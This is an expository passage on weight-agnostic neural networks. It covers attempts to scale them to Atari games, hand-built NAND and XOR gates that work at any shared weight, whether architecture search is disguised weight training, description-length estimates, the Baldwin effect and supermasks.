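The most direct test on harder tasks is Mone's 2023 thesis on five Atari video games. Mone gave the networks either the 128 numbers in the console's memory or an encoder's summary of the screen, and compared them with three standard methods that train weights by gradients. Without fine-tuning, the weight-agnostic networks were not competitive. The search often stalled. In Battle Zone it ran for almost 500 generations without adding a hidden unit, and in Name This Game it settled on a network with seven hidden units. Mone sets aside the apparently good score in Double Dunk because it came from an unexpected behaviour.

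Fine-tuning the individual weights improved performance considerably when the input was the console's memory. In Battle Zone, the tuned network did about as well as two of the standard methods and better than the third. In Phoenix, it beat two and fell slightly short of the other. The Battle Zone network had no hidden units, only direct connections from inputs to outputs, so its performance must have come mostly from the tuned weights rather than the architecture.

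Mone's searches were also small. Each generation had 32 networks, so 500 generations produced about 16,000 candidates, compared with nearly 200,000 for the much easier pole task. The encoder was also limited because Mone trained it on images from a player that moved at random and rarely reached the later parts of a game. The thesis shows that a small-scale version of the search fails on Atari games, but doesn't establish how a search on the original scale would perform.

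Results were better in a student project on two small tasks that give a reward only for complete success. Tobi-Tob reports in *Exploring Sparse Reward Environments with Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* that evolved networks learned to get a weak car up a hill and to land a spacecraft, while the conventional methods never reached the goal unless they also received rewards for partial progress. This advantage may come more from evolution than from shared weights. The project's table of results lacks the natural comparison, a search that evolved ordinary weights.

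Pedersen and Risi took an ordinary, fully connected network with fixed random weights and evolved its units instead of its structure. In the simpler version, each unit has two adjustable numbers. One multiplies the unit's input, and the other is added to it. In the fuller version, each unit has six numbers and a small memory.

| Task | Weight-agnostic, best shared weight | Two numbers per unit | Six numbers per unit |
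|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 723 | 892 | 916 |
| Walker | 261 | 239 | 295 |
| Car | 608 | 820 | 822 |

They warn that the results are not directly comparable because the optimization methods differ, and they suggest that tuning the units may be easier than finding a structure from scratch. A more basic difference is that their method does adjust the weights, though only in groups, because multiplying a unit's input by a number has the same effect as multiplying all the weights that lead into it by that number. Even the simpler version of their method has 396 numbers to set for the pole task, compared with one for Gaier and Ha's network at its best shared weight.

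Two other projects use spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses as nerve cells do. *Evolving Connectivity for Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) proposes searching over the probability that each connection exists instead of its weight. *Dive into the Power of Neuronal Heterogeneity* (2023) keeps random weights fixed and varies the properties of the units. It also states that the original method can take a lot of computation.

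Researchers have also used the same weight for every connection in ordinary architecture search. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) runs each candidate network twice, with a different constant weight on all its connections each time, and computes a score from the two sets of outputs. An earlier method used several sets of random weights instead, which made its scores noisy. The score is meant to predict which architecture will be most accurate after training, so a good score doesn't show that the network can do anything untrained.

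### Whether the method has scaled

No one appears to have scaled the method to substantially harder tasks. Mone's work on Atari games is the most serious attempt, and the untuned networks lost. Since 2019, researchers have mostly cited the result as a demonstration rather than extending the method. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), for instance, mentions it in a survey of earlier work as evidence that wiring alone can favour useful solutions.

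Part of the obstacle is that the networks grow slowly. A single change to a parent adds at most one connection to the total, and half of the changes add none. If selection had no effect on size, a line of descent that began with the digit task's roughly 128 connections would have about 2,200 after 4,096 generations. The actual network has 1,849. At that pace, a network with a million connections would take about two million generations, each with hundreds of networks to test.

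Bigger steps could avoid this problem. The reviewer who asked for CIFAR suggested building networks from small repeating patterns, so that one change could add many connections at once. Gaier and Ha proposed borrowing methods that use gradients to search for architectures. Either might work, but faster growth would not by itself make good architectures easier to find. Mone's search in Battle Zone got stuck before its networks had grown at all.

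## Building logic gates that do not depend on the shared weight

The searches so far show only which weight-agnostic networks evolution managed to find, and others may exist. Mone's failed searches on Atari games, for example, don't rule out a weight-agnostic network that plays them well. Building networks by hand is one way to learn what is possible. This is fairly easy for logical functions, because NAND gates alone are enough to build all of them.

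### NAND is enough for every logical function

A logic gate takes true or false inputs and produces a true or false output. A NAND gate, short for "not and", outputs false only when both inputs are true.

| a | b | a NAND b |
|---|---|---|
| false | false | true |
| false | true | true |
| true | false | true |
| true | true | false |

A Boolean function is any rule that turns a fixed number of true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. NAND is functionally complete, meaning that NAND gates alone can compute every Boolean function. To see why, start with the three basic operations:

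- NOT a is a NAND a.
- a AND b is NOT (a NAND b).
- a OR b is (NOT a) NAND (NOT b).

AND, OR and NOT can together reproduce any truth table. Each row where the output should be true gets an AND that is true only for that row, and an OR joins all the ANDs. For XOR, this gives (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b).

This recipe always works but can use far more units than necessary. According to *Building Logic from Neurons*, a chapter of a university course, it takes up to n + 2ⁿ + 1 units for n inputs, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. Much smaller networks can compute most functions of practical interest, according to the same chapter, but finding the smallest one is in general NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known.

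### Early networks of logic gates

The idea of computing logic with a network of simple units is older than the idea of training one. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, modelled a nerve cell as a unit that either fires or stays silent. The unit fires when the number of active excitatory connections reaches its threshold and no inhibitory connection is active. A unit with two excitatory inputs computes AND if its threshold is 2 and OR if its threshold is 1.

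McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of these units can compute any logical expression that is false when all its inputs are false. The restriction exists because a network without loops stays inactive if nothing stimulates it. NAND is true when both inputs are false, so it needs an extra input that is always active, like the bias input in a modern network. To illustrate their method, they designed a small network that reproduces an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin only briefly.

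All excitatory connections in these networks count equally, so in a sense they already share one weight. The networks differ in their wiring, their thresholds and which connections inhibit. But they are not weight-agnostic, because the thresholds stay fixed when the strength of the connections changes. Suppose every excitatory connection had strength w instead of 1. The AND unit should fire when both inputs are active (2w ≥ 2) but not when only one is (w < 2), so it works only if w is at least 1 and less than 2. With ten inputs and a threshold of 10, w would have to be between 1 and about 1.11.

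In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing described networks made entirely of NAND gates. Each unit takes its two inputs from randomly chosen units in the network. At each clock tick, it multiplies their previous states, which are 0 or 1, and subtracts the product from 1. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, point out that this rule is NAND and that such networks can therefore perform any Boolean operation. Turing's five-unit example settles into a cycle of two states after three ticks, but he noted that large networks can behave in very complicated ways.

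Turing wanted to organize such a network after building it at random. In a second design, he replaced each connection with a small circuit that has two main settings. It either inverts the signal or blocks it and sends a constant 1. The choice of settings determines which connections stay active, much as a supermask does. Turing claimed that with enough units and suitable settings these networks could do any job, but he did not prove it.

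Copeland and Proudfoot found that the claim is false for the networks as Turing defined them, because those networks cannot compute XOR. A NAND gate whose inputs are both inverted computes OR, so while the settings stay fixed, every unit outputs the OR of its active inputs. A network of ORs can never switch from true to false when another input becomes true, but XOR must do so when one input is already true and the other becomes true. Copeland and Proudfoot repair the design by putting two of the small circuits on each connection, so that one inversion can cancel the other.

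A negative shared weight inverts every signal that passes through a connection, so a weight-agnostic gate has to cancel that inversion. Its threshold also has to grow and shrink with the weight.

### A NAND gate for every nonzero shared weight

The following gate meets both requirements. It is this text's own construction, not Gaier and Ha's, although it needs only units from their list of ten. Let +1 stand for true and −1 for false. The gate has three hidden units:

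- A linear unit receives the constant 1.
- An inverting unit receives x₁.
- A second inverting unit receives x₂.

All three connect to an output unit, and every connection has weight w. The linear unit outputs w, and the inverting units output −wx₁ and −wx₂. The output unit multiplies each of these by w again, so its sum is

w · w + w · (−wx₁) + w · (−wx₂) = w²(1 − x₁ − x₂).

| x₁ | x₂ | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | Sum at the output unit | Meaning of its sign |
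|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 3 | 3w² | true |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | w² | true |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | w² | true |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −w² | false |

The sign of the sum gives the NAND of the inputs for every nonzero w. Each path from an input to the output has two connections, so a negative weight inverts the signal twice and the inversions cancel. The constant 1 acts as the threshold. It also passes through two connections, so it scales by w² along with the inputs.

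The linear unit makes the paths equally long, as does the one in the earlier XOR network. Without it, the sum would be w − w²(x₁ + x₂). For any negative w, this is negative when exactly one input is true, so the gate would give the wrong answer.

### XOR from four gates

Four NAND gates are enough for XOR:

- g₁ = x₁ NAND x₂
- g₂ = x₁ NAND g₁
- g₃ = x₂ NAND g₁
- y = g₂ NAND g₃

For now, assume each gate's output unit clips its sum, so that values above 1 become 1 and values below −1 become −1. Suppose x₁ = +1 (true), x₂ = −1 (false) and the shared weight is −2.

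In the first gate, the linear unit outputs −2. The inverting unit for x₁ receives −2 and outputs 2, and the one for x₂ receives 2 and outputs −2. The output unit multiplies all three by −2 and gets 4 − 4 + 4 = 4, which it clips to 1. So g₁ is true. The other gates follow the formula w²(1 − first input − second input), with w² = 4:

| Gate | Inputs | Sum | Output after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
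| g₁ | +1, −1 | 4 | +1 |
| g₂ | +1, +1 | −4 | −1 |
| g₃ | −1, +1 | 4 | +1 |
| y | −1, +1 | 4 | +1 |

The final output is true, as it should be when exactly one input is true. A weight of 2 gives exactly the same table.

This circuit has 16 units and 24 connections, whereas the earlier XOR network had three units and four connections. If true and false are +1 and −1, one unit with two connections is enough. A Gaussian unit connected directly to both inputs gives its maximum output when they differ, because their weighted sum is 0, and a lower output when they agree, because the sum is ±2w. *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*, a blog post about training small networks on logic, reports that one cosine unit can also compute XOR, though with considerable error. These single-unit solutions depend on an activation function that happens to suit XOR, whereas NAND gates can be combined to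 compute any Boolean function.

### Why chained gates need bounded activations

A single gate only has to get the sign right, but in a circuit the next gate also uses the size of the signal, so NAND gates without a bounded activation at the output soon give wrong answers. For example, at w = 1, a gate with two false inputs has a sum of 3. If the next gate receives that 3 and a false input of −1, it computes 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, which means false, although the correct output for one true and one false input is true.

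Signals that are too weak also cause errors. If two true signals both have size s, the sum at the next gate is w²(1 − 2s), which is negative, as it should be, only when s is greater than ½. A circuit of any depth therefore needs its gates to restore signals to roughly standard sizes, a process engineers call level restoration.

Turing relied on the same principle for storing information. He considered a capacitor charged to either +100 or −100 volts. Heat makes any reading of the voltage slightly wrong, but the chance of getting its sign wrong is negligible. If a machine uses only the sign, the small errors don't accumulate from one step to the next.

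The step function, which outputs 1 for a positive sum and 0 otherwise, restores levels exactly. It requires coding true as 1 and false as 0, which takes a slightly larger gate. The constant goes to three linear units, and each input goes to two inverting units. The sum is then w²(3 − 2x₁ − 2x₂), which takes the values 3w², w², w² and −w² for the four rows, as before. The step function turns these into 1, 1, 1 and 0, so every gate in the circuit receives exact values, however deep the circuit and however small the nonzero weight.

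Clipping works nearly as well in the original gate. The smallest sum the gate can produce from exact inputs has size w², so clipping returns exactly +1 or −1 if |w| is at least 1. At |w| = 1, it preserves exact values but can't restore weakened ones to full size. At |w| = 2, it turns any pair of inputs with sizes from 0.625 to 1 into an exact output. If |w| is below 1, the signals shrink. At |w| = 0.5, one true and one false input produce a signal of only 0.25, and two of those signals make the next gate output true when it should output false.

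Gaier and Ha's list includes tanh but not clipping. Tanh never quite reaches 1 or −1, so some signal loss is unavoidable. At w = 1, a gate with one true and one false input has a sum of 1 and outputs tanh(1), or about 0.76. If two signals of that size enter another gate, the sum is 1 − 2 × 0.76 = −0.52 and the output is about −0.48, so the signal has shrunk from 1 to 0.48 in size after two gates.

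At w = 1, the tanh version of the XOR circuit still gets the sign right for all four pairs of exact inputs. But a chain of three such circuits, which should output true when an odd number of its four inputs are true, fails for the inputs true, true, false and false. All three circuits should output a negative value, meaning false, but they output −0.28, −0.06 and +0.13 in turn, so the final answer is wrong.

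A larger weight prevents this. Suppose every signal entering a gate has a size between m and 1. The hardest case is two true inputs of size m, which give a sum of size w²(2m − 1). One true and one false input give at least w²m, and two false inputs give more still. So the output is always at least m in size, with the correct sign, if

tanh(w²(2m − 1)) ≥ m.

The same argument applies when the output enters another gate, and so on to any depth. One value of m between ½ and 1 that satisfies the condition is enough. The smallest w² that allows such a value is about 1.79, with m near 0.85, so tanh circuits of any depth work when |w| is above about 1.34. At |w| = 2, no signal falls below 0.999.

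The condition is slightly stricter than necessary because it allows true signals to be as weak as false ones. The weakest outputs are false ones, which come from two true inputs. Tracking true and false signals separately lowers the limit to about 1.23. Below that, a sufficiently deep circuit can fail, as the chain at w = 1 did.

The gate can also work at smaller weights if it has more hidden units. Using k copies of each hidden unit multiplies every contribution to the sum by k, so w² becomes kw². At |w| = 0.5, eight copies make kw² equal to 2, which is above 1.79. A tanh circuit with eight copies therefore works at all six shared weights that Gaier and Ha used in their search, the smallest of which are ±0.5. Reaching |w| = 0.1 would take 180 copies. Unlike a circuit that uses the step function, a tanh circuit with any fixed number of copies fails when the weight is close enough to zero.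 The copies and the inverting units also seem to do the job of weights, an objection the next section discusses.

*Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks* gives a similar reason for preferring functions that level off at their extremes. A linear unit trained to compute AND produced 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67 for the four pairs of inputs, which were correct only after rounding. Functions that levelled off at the target values made exact solutions easier to represent because the parameters had more freedom. In a weight-agnostic gate, that freedom allows the shared weight to change without changing the output.

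### How ReLU networks respond to a shared weight

ReLU networks can compute logic well when someone chooses their weights. *Towards Fast and Understandable Computations*, by Alvarez, Urenda and colleagues, studies versions of AND and OR for degrees of truth between 0 and 1. It shows that a single unit can compute such operations only if its activation function is essentially equivalent to ReLU. AND becomes max(0, a + b − 1), and OR becomes min(a + b, 1), which equals 1 − max(1 − (a + b), 0). For inputs of exactly 0 and 1, these formulas give the usual truth tables, and OR also has the clipping that level restoration needs. But the formulas require weights and constants of both signs, which a shared weight can't supply.

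With a shared weight, ReLU has a simple property. For any positive w, ReLU(wz) = w · ReLU(z), because multiplying a number by w does not change its sign. Consider a layered network, in which connections run only from one layer to the next, with L layers of weights and no biases. At the first layer of weights, the shared weight multiplies every signal by w. The second layer multiplies everything by w again, and so on, so that

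output at shared weight w = wᴸ × output at shared weight 1.

Changing a positive shared weight therefore changes only the scale of the outputs. If the answer is whichever output is largest, as in recognizing digits, every positive weight gives the same answer. Such a network is weight-agnostic over positive weights in a rather trivial sense, since it is equally accurate at all of them. For a negative weight w, the same argument shows that the output is |w|ᴸ times the output at −1, so all nonzero weights produce just two different functions, apart from scale.

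Nothing in such a network returns signals to a standard size. With 20 layers, changing the shared weight from 1 to 0.5 shrinks the output to about a millionth of its size, and changing it from 1 to 2 makes the output about a million times larger. A fixed cut-off between true and false would not work for both weights.

A network made only of ReLU units also cannot compute NAND or XOR with a positive shared weight. Raising an input never lowers any signal in such a network, but both functions must sometimes switch from true to false when an input becomes true. Inverting units remove this limit and keep the scaling rule, because multiplying their input by w also multiplies their output by w. The same is true of linear and absolute-value units, which is why the output of the earlier XOR network scaled with w².

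Scaling could also be useful in larger circuits if linear units pass the constant 1 forward from layer to layer, because the constant then shrinks or grows with the signals and their relative sizes stay correct. With inverting units for the minus signs and copies for weights larger than 1, a layered ReLU network can compute any Boolean function at every positive shared weight, and only the scale of its output depends on the weight. But the designer has to keep every path the same length. A bounded activation removes this requirement between gates because it resets the size of the signal, so x₁ in the XOR circuit can go both to the first gate and directly to the second.

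### Independent random weights break the gate

Suppose each of the six connections in the original NAND gate has its own random weight, equally likely to be positive or negative. Let p₀ be the product of the two weights on the constant's path, and let p₁ and p₂ be the products on the paths from x₁ and x₂. The sum at the output unit becomes

p₀ − p₁x₁ − p₂x₂,

and its sign is correct for all four pairs of inputs only if

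- p₀ + p₁ + p₂ > 0
- p₀ + p₁ − p₂ > 0
- p₀ − p₁ + p₂ > 0
- p₀ − p₁ − p₂ < 0.

Adding the second and third conditions gives 2p₀ > 0. Subtracting the fourth from the second gives 2p₁ > 0, and subtracting it from the third gives 2p₂ > 0. All three products must therefore be positive. Each is positive half the time, so the gate works in at most one draw out of eight.

The chance that the gate works is one in eight if the weights all have the same size and only their signs are random. If the sizes vary too, each product must also be smaller than the sum of the other two, as with the sides of a triangle. For weights drawn uniformly from −2 to 2, this lowers the chance to about 3%.

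Extra copies of the hidden units do not make the signs more likely to be right. Each path product becomes a sum of k random products, which is still as likely to be negative as positive, so the chance that a gate works is still at most one in eight. In an XOR circuit with separate weights in every gate, the chance that all four gates work is at most 1 in 4,096, and for uniformly distributed weights it is about one in a million. The circuit could still occasionally give the right answers if errors in different gates cancelled out.

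These figures are for a gate with fixed wiring. They don't rule out logic in random networks, since a wide random layer may contain a unit that computes AND. But they fit the poor results Gaier and Ha got when they gave each connection its own random weight during the search.

Differences in size alone are much less harmful. As in the earlier four-connection XOR network, weights with the same sign can differ by up to about 40%. Level restoration also helps, because if each gate resets its output, the effects of unequal weights do not build up along the circuit.

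### Existence does not guarantee that a search will succeed

For any Boolean function, the step version of the gate can be used to build a feed-forward architecture of linear, inverting and step units that computes the function exactly at every nonzero shared weight. Tanh gives a similar result for every shared weight above about 1.34 in magnitude, or for smaller weights with enough copies. Being weight-agnostic therefore does not limit which logical functions a network can compute, although it may make the network larger.

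The result doesn't show that an evolutionary search would find these circuits. Even a single gate can be hard to find with Gaier and Ha's method. Suppose the score is the number of correct rows in the NAND table, averaged over their six shared weights, and any output above zero counts as true. A network that sends only the constant through a linear unit to the output always gives "true" and scores 3 out of 4 with two connections. To turn it into a NAND gate, the search has to add a connection from each input and insert an inverting unit into each. On the most direct routes, the three networks in between score 2.33, 3 and 2.67. None of them scores higher than the simpler network they started from, and the score improves only with the fourth change.

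The search can sometimes cross such gaps, because lower-ranked networks occasionally become parents. It can probably find a single gate, but it is much less likely to find a circuit of thousands of gates unless partly finished versions already score well. The inverting units in the pole network show that evolution can find such pieces when each one is useful immediately, but Gaier and Ha don't report finding chains of logic gates in any of their networks.

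The early work on networks of gates did not solve this problem either. Networks of McCulloch and Pitts's units cannot learn, as *Building Logic from Neurons* points out, so someone has to design every connection. According to Copeland and Proudfoot, Turing regarded training methods for his networks as a central problem but had no training algorithm for the networks of NAND gates.

Modern training methods do not always find a logic function that a network can represent. In *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*, single units with a specially designed activation function could represent almost every three-input Boolean function exactly, but training sometimes got stuck before finding a solution. The outcome depended heavily on the starting values and training settings, although larger networks learned more easily.

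The step function, which makes these circuits exact at every nonzero weight, is even harder to train. Gradient methods, the standard way to train networks, adjust a weight according to how much a small change in it would alter the output. A step unit's output changes only when its sum crosses zero, so these methods get almost no information about how to adjust its weights. Gaier and Ha mention that gradient methods still struggle to train models with such discrete parts.

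## Whether choosing the wiring is training under another name

The hand-built NAND gate gets its minus signs from inverting units, and the tanh version compensates for small weights with extra copies of units. Ordinary networks use their weights for both. This suggests the objection that the search for weight-agnostic networks may really be a form of weight training that encodes the weights as wiring.

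### The objection, premise by premise

The argument runs as follows:

1. The search uses the task's rewards to decide which architectures to keep.
2. A missing connection has the same effect as a connection with weight 0.
3. An inverting unit has the same effect as a weight of −1.
4. Several copies of a unit have the same effect as one unit with a larger whole-number weight.
5. So the search uses rewards to set weights, although only coarse ones.

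The architecture search uses rewards, and Gaier and Ha used the same rewards later to train the individual weights of the finished networks. For the pole and the walker, that training tried 384 sets of weights per generation, 16 times each, for 3,000 generations, or about 18 million attempts at each task. The search for the pole architecture made about 1.2 million attempts, if it ran each candidate once per shared weight. Both procedures try random variants and use the average reward to decide what to try next.

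The equivalences between wiring and weights are exact. For example, the weight-agnostic XOR network multiplies its inputs by the same numbers as the two-connection network with trained weights of 1 and −1, apart from a factor of w². In the pole network, three inverting units on the cart's position x together contribute −3w²x, as would a single linear unit with weights w and −3w.

The search's changes also translate into weight changes. Adding a connection raises a coarse weight from 0 to 1, in units of the shared weight, and replacing a linear unit with an inverting one flips a sign. The search never removes a connection, so a coarse weight can't return directly to 0.

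In the released software, the architecture is a weight matrix. In *MNIST without training the weights* (zengqg, 2019), a question posted about the code, a user reports an accuracy of 5.68% on the digits, which is worse than guessing. Gaier replies that the file in question holds only the wiring, as a giant square matrix of weights, nearly all of them 0. Before a normal test, the program marks the missing connections as "not a number" and replaces every other entry with the shared weight.

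Not every structural choice can be translated into a choice of weights, however. No weight turns a linear unit into a Gaussian one, and the pole network can't swing the pole up without its Gaussian unit. One could reply that the choice from a list of ten functions is still a setting that the search adjusts by reward. That is fair, but the conclusion then becomes that the search trains an architecture, part of which amounts to coarse weights. Another reviewer described the method similarly, as an attempt to "train on the network architecture independently of the weight values."

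### How well the replies work

Weight-agnostic networks keep working when their weights are rescaled, and a search at a single fixed weight doesn't produce this property. One argument that choosing the wiring isn't training relies on this, because trained weights are particular values. But a trained, layered ReLU network without biases can also keep working when its weights are rescaled, so the property doesn't show that a network is untrained.

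Testing a range of shared weights also varies only one number. The ratios and signs of the coarse weights stay as the search left them. Giving each connection its own random weight scrambles these ratios and signs, and performance collapses, as one would expect if the solution consisted largely of coarse weights. The reviewer who questioned the need for a range of weights called the shared weights a one-dimensional manifold, meaning a line through the space of all possible weights. The networks work along much of that line and mostly fail away from it.

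Gaier and Ha can also reply that their networks remain trainable. In the web version of their paper, they explain that they start from the best shared weight and learn an offset for each connection. This produces large gains on the pole and car tasks. There would have been less to gain if the search had already done everything that ordinary training does. But the objection says only that the search sets weights coarsely, which is compatible with these gains. Gaier and Ha suggest that such networks might adapt quickly when examples are few, but they don't report whether the networks learn from fewer attempts than conventional ones.

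The best reply is that the claim was narrow to begin with. The abstract describes architectures that perform a task "without any explicit weight training," and Gaier and Ha write that their approach "learns network architectures of increasing complexity by adding connections." They therefore accept that their method learns, and deny only that it learns weight values. They go further in a few sentences, writing, for instance, that sampling the weights ensures that performance is "a product of the network topology alone." That is too strong, because the activation functions also matter and the networks need weights that are at least roughly equal.

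### Counting the bits

Description length, the number of bits needed to specify an object, gives a rough estimate of how much information the search put into the architecture, whether or not the search counts as training. The minimum is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can compute this, so in practice people choose a particular code and count the bits it needs, which gives an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity.

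The related principle of minimum description length favors the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe both the model and the data with the model's help. Gaier and Ha came to see their work this way while trying to understand the bug that led them to the shared weight. Earlier researchers had used the principle to simplify weights, for example by adding noise to them, since a weight that tolerates noise needs only a few digits. Weight-agnostic networks take this to an extreme because a single rough number describes all the weights. Picking one of the six values used in the search takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

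The architecture takes far more. The digit network has 1,849 connections, but the paper doesn't give its number of units. Suppose there are 300, including the 256 pixel inputs. There are then 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs of units, and specifying which 1,849 of them have a connection takes

log₂ C(44,850, 1,849) ≈ 11,100 bits,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A linear classifier for the same 16 × 16 images has 256 weights and a bias for each of the ten digits, or 2,570 numbers. At 4 bits each, they take about 10,300 bits. On these assumptions, the wiring takes about as many bits to write down as the trained weights of a classifier with similar accuracy.

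The near match is partly luck, because both figures depend on the assumptions.

| Object | Assumptions | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Digit network, wiring | 300 units, any pair may connect | 11,100 |
| Digit network, wiring | 300 units, only pairs that can connect | 7,400 |
| Digit network, wiring and activation functions | about 1,130 units | 21,000 |
| Linear classifier | 4 bits per weight | 10,300 |
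| Linear classifier | 8 bits per weight | 20,600 |

The second row leaves out impossible connections, such as those between two pixels. The third row drops the assumption of 300 units, which may well be too low because it allows only about 33 hidden units. The search adds units and connections with equal probability. If selection favoured neither, about half of the connections gained during the search would have come with a new unit, giving roughly 860 hidden units. A more efficient code could save up to about a third of the 21,000 bits, because renumbering the hidden units doesn't change the network.

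These figures are illustrative rather than measured. Gaier and Ha took their 91.6% accuracy figure for a linear classifier from a 1998 paper, and rounding such a classifier's weights to 4 bits might lower its accuracy. Some of the digit network's connections may also contribute almost nothing, in which case a network with a shorter description would be nearly as accurate. But every version of the count gives thousands of bits for the architecture and fewer than three for the shared weight.

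The training labels can be used to check whether these bits save more than they take up. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and without a model each label takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, for a total of about 199,000 bits. A classifier that is right 91.9% of the time reduces this to about 0.66 bits per label, or 40,000 bits in total. (The 91.9% is accuracy on test images, used here as a stand-in for accuracy on training images.) An architecture that takes 11,000 bits to describe therefore shortens the description of the labels by about 159,000 bits. Wiring chosen without using the labels could do this only by extraordinary luck, so the information must have come from the labels through the search.

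Training the individual weights adds little by this measure. It raises the accuracy to 94.2%, which reduces the bits needed for the labels by another 9,500, but specifying 1,849 separate weights takes 7,400 bits at 4 bits each and 14,800 at 8.

### How much selection went into the network

The search for the digit network tested 960 networks in each of 4,096 generations, or about 3.9 million candidates. It ran each candidate on 1,000 images at six shared weight values, for a total of nearly 24 billion classifications. All nine runs together would come to about 35 million candidates.

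If the search had drawn its 3.9 million candidate architectures at random, picking the best one could not account for thousands of bits. The best would be about a one-in-3.9-million find, which is only about 22 bits (log₂ of 3.9 million).

Evolution can do much better because its choices accumulate. Each parent is the winner of a tournament among 32 networks, which can contribute at most 5 bits. Over 4,096 generations, a line of descent could accumulate about 20,000 bits, leaving aside the few networks that the algorithm copies unchanged. The real amount must be well below this limit, since many tournaments compare near-copies, and a test on 1,000 images can't rank them reliably. Even so, the limit is high enough that selection could have supplied most of the information in the wiring.

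### What "without trained weights" means

"Without training" refers to the individual connections. Nothing sets their weights one by one, and once the network is finished, feedback from the task is needed at most to choose a single weight that all the connections share.

A network that works "without training" can still depend on data and optimization. The digit network depends on labelled images as much as a conventional classifier does. The conference that accepted Gaier and Ha's paper described it carefully, saying that networks with random weights can perform tasks "if the architecture has been optimized appropriately." The search for that architecture may also take a lot of computation, and the network may contain a lot of information about its task.

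A training history that starts only after someone has fixed the architecture can leave out the part that matters most for working out what a network can do. In the digit network, every connection has the same weight value, and a log of weight updates would be empty. Someone could still, in principle, work out the whole computation from the wiring and activation functions, and a log of the search would include millions of rejected candidates.

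### The Baldwin effect and Hinton and Nowlan's experiment

Biologists usually distinguish evolution from learning. They don't say that a duckling trained to swim, although natural selection acted on its ancestors for a very long time. But learning during life can influence what evolves. In 1896, James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that animals able to learn a useful behaviour survive more often, which gives selection time to favour genes that make the behaviour easier to acquire. In this process, called the Baldwin effect, offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. Gaier and Ha cite a simulation of it as a forerunner of their method.

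Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, imagined a neural network with 20 possible connections, only one combination of which is useful. Each connection has a gene with three possible forms: a 1 means the connection is present, a 0 means it is absent, and a "?" leaves a switch for the organism to set by learning. The organism learns by trying random settings of its switches, and keeps them if they produce the useful network.

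*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes a version in which the good combination is all 1s. There are 1,000 organisms, each with 1,000 learning trials. At the start, half of the genes are "?", a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0. An organism that finds the good network early is more likely to become a parent.

Without learning, evolution has little chance of finding the good network. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, and almost-correct networks have no fitness advantage. A generation of 1,000 organisms with random genes has about a 0.1% chance of containing the right combination, and mating with a different organism would probably break it up. Hinton and Nowlan never saw evolution solve the problem without learning. With learning, about three of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrong gene, and there is a roughly 40% chance that at least one of them finds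 the good network during its life. If one does, selection can favor its genes.

According to Houghton, the wrong genes disappear within about 20 generations, and the population then settles at about 55% 1s and 45% "?". The good network takes 20 bits to specify, one for each connection, so the genes supply about 11 of them and each organism must learn the other nine. Hinton and Nowlan explain that there is little selection pressure to fix the last few genes, because an organism can set a few switches in a few trials. This seems to explain two or three undecided genes better than nine, since nine switches have 512 settings and take about half a lifetime of guessing. Perhaps the correct form of some genes had already died out by chance.

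Houghton gets a similar result without learning. He groups organisms in fours and counts a group as fit if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member has the correct form. The average number of correct genes rises quickly from 6 to 16 and then only slowly towards 20, because at 16 a group already has a 97% chance of being fit. In both simulations, selection favors partial solutions, but it weakens once learning or cooperation can fill the remaining gaps.

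Gaier and Ha's search also rewards partial solutions, since an architecture that works at one of six shared weights scores higher than one that works at none. But the search only partly resembles Hinton and Nowlan's experiment. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms keep a good setting once they find it, so selection favours those that find one quickly. Gaier and Ha mostly rank networks by their average score over all six weights, which favours networks that tolerate poor weights. Only the ranking rule that counts the best score, used in 20% of cases, rewards a single good weight beyond its effect on the average.

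Ordinary architecture search is closer to the Baldwin effect, because in its basic form it scores trained candidates but passes on only their architectures. Training can supply whatever the architecture lacks, just as learning sets the undecided genes. Gaier and Ha's candidates don't learn, so the architecture has to supply everything except the value of the single weight that all connections share.

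## What networks with random weights already compute

Networks with a separate random weight on every connection mostly fail at their tasks, but they can do much more if someone chooses which connections to keep or trains a layer to suit the random weights. Several methods work roughly this way, and they differ in which parts of the network they leave random.

| Method | What stays random | What the task determines |
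|---|---|---|
| Supermask | all the weights | which connections to keep |
| Random features | the weights into the hidden layer | the weights of the last layer |
| Reservoir | the weights of a network with loops | the weights of the last layer |
| Random transformer | the weights of all the middle layers | the weights of the first and last layers |
| Logic gate network | the wiring | the logic gate each unit applies |

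### Supermasks

Supermasks came out of work on the lottery ticket hypothesis, Frankle and Carbin's 2019 claim that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that trains as well alone as the whole network does. To find it, they trained the large network, deleted the connections whose weights ended up small, reset the remaining weights to their random starting values, and trained again. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues tested the subnetwork before the second training. Deleting connections alone had raised the untrained network's accuracy on MNIST from the usual 10% to nearly 40%.

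The random weights were untrained, but a trained network determined which ones were deleted. Zhou and colleagues point out that many of the deleted weights had been moving towards zero during training, so setting them to zero moves them in roughly the direction training would have. A stricter rule, which favours connections whose weights ended up large without changing sign, raised the score to about 80% on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10. Guessing gives 10% on both.

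They then trained the mask directly:

1. Draw the weights at random and freeze them.
2. Give each connection an adjustable number, and convert that number into a probability between 0 and 1.
3. At each training step, keep each connection with its own probability and set the others to zero.
4. Use gradients to adjust the probabilities, but never the weights.

These are the best scores for a fully connected network on MNIST and a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10:

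| What training changed | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask taken from trained weights | 79.3% | 24.0% |
| Mask trained directly | 95.3% | 65.3% |
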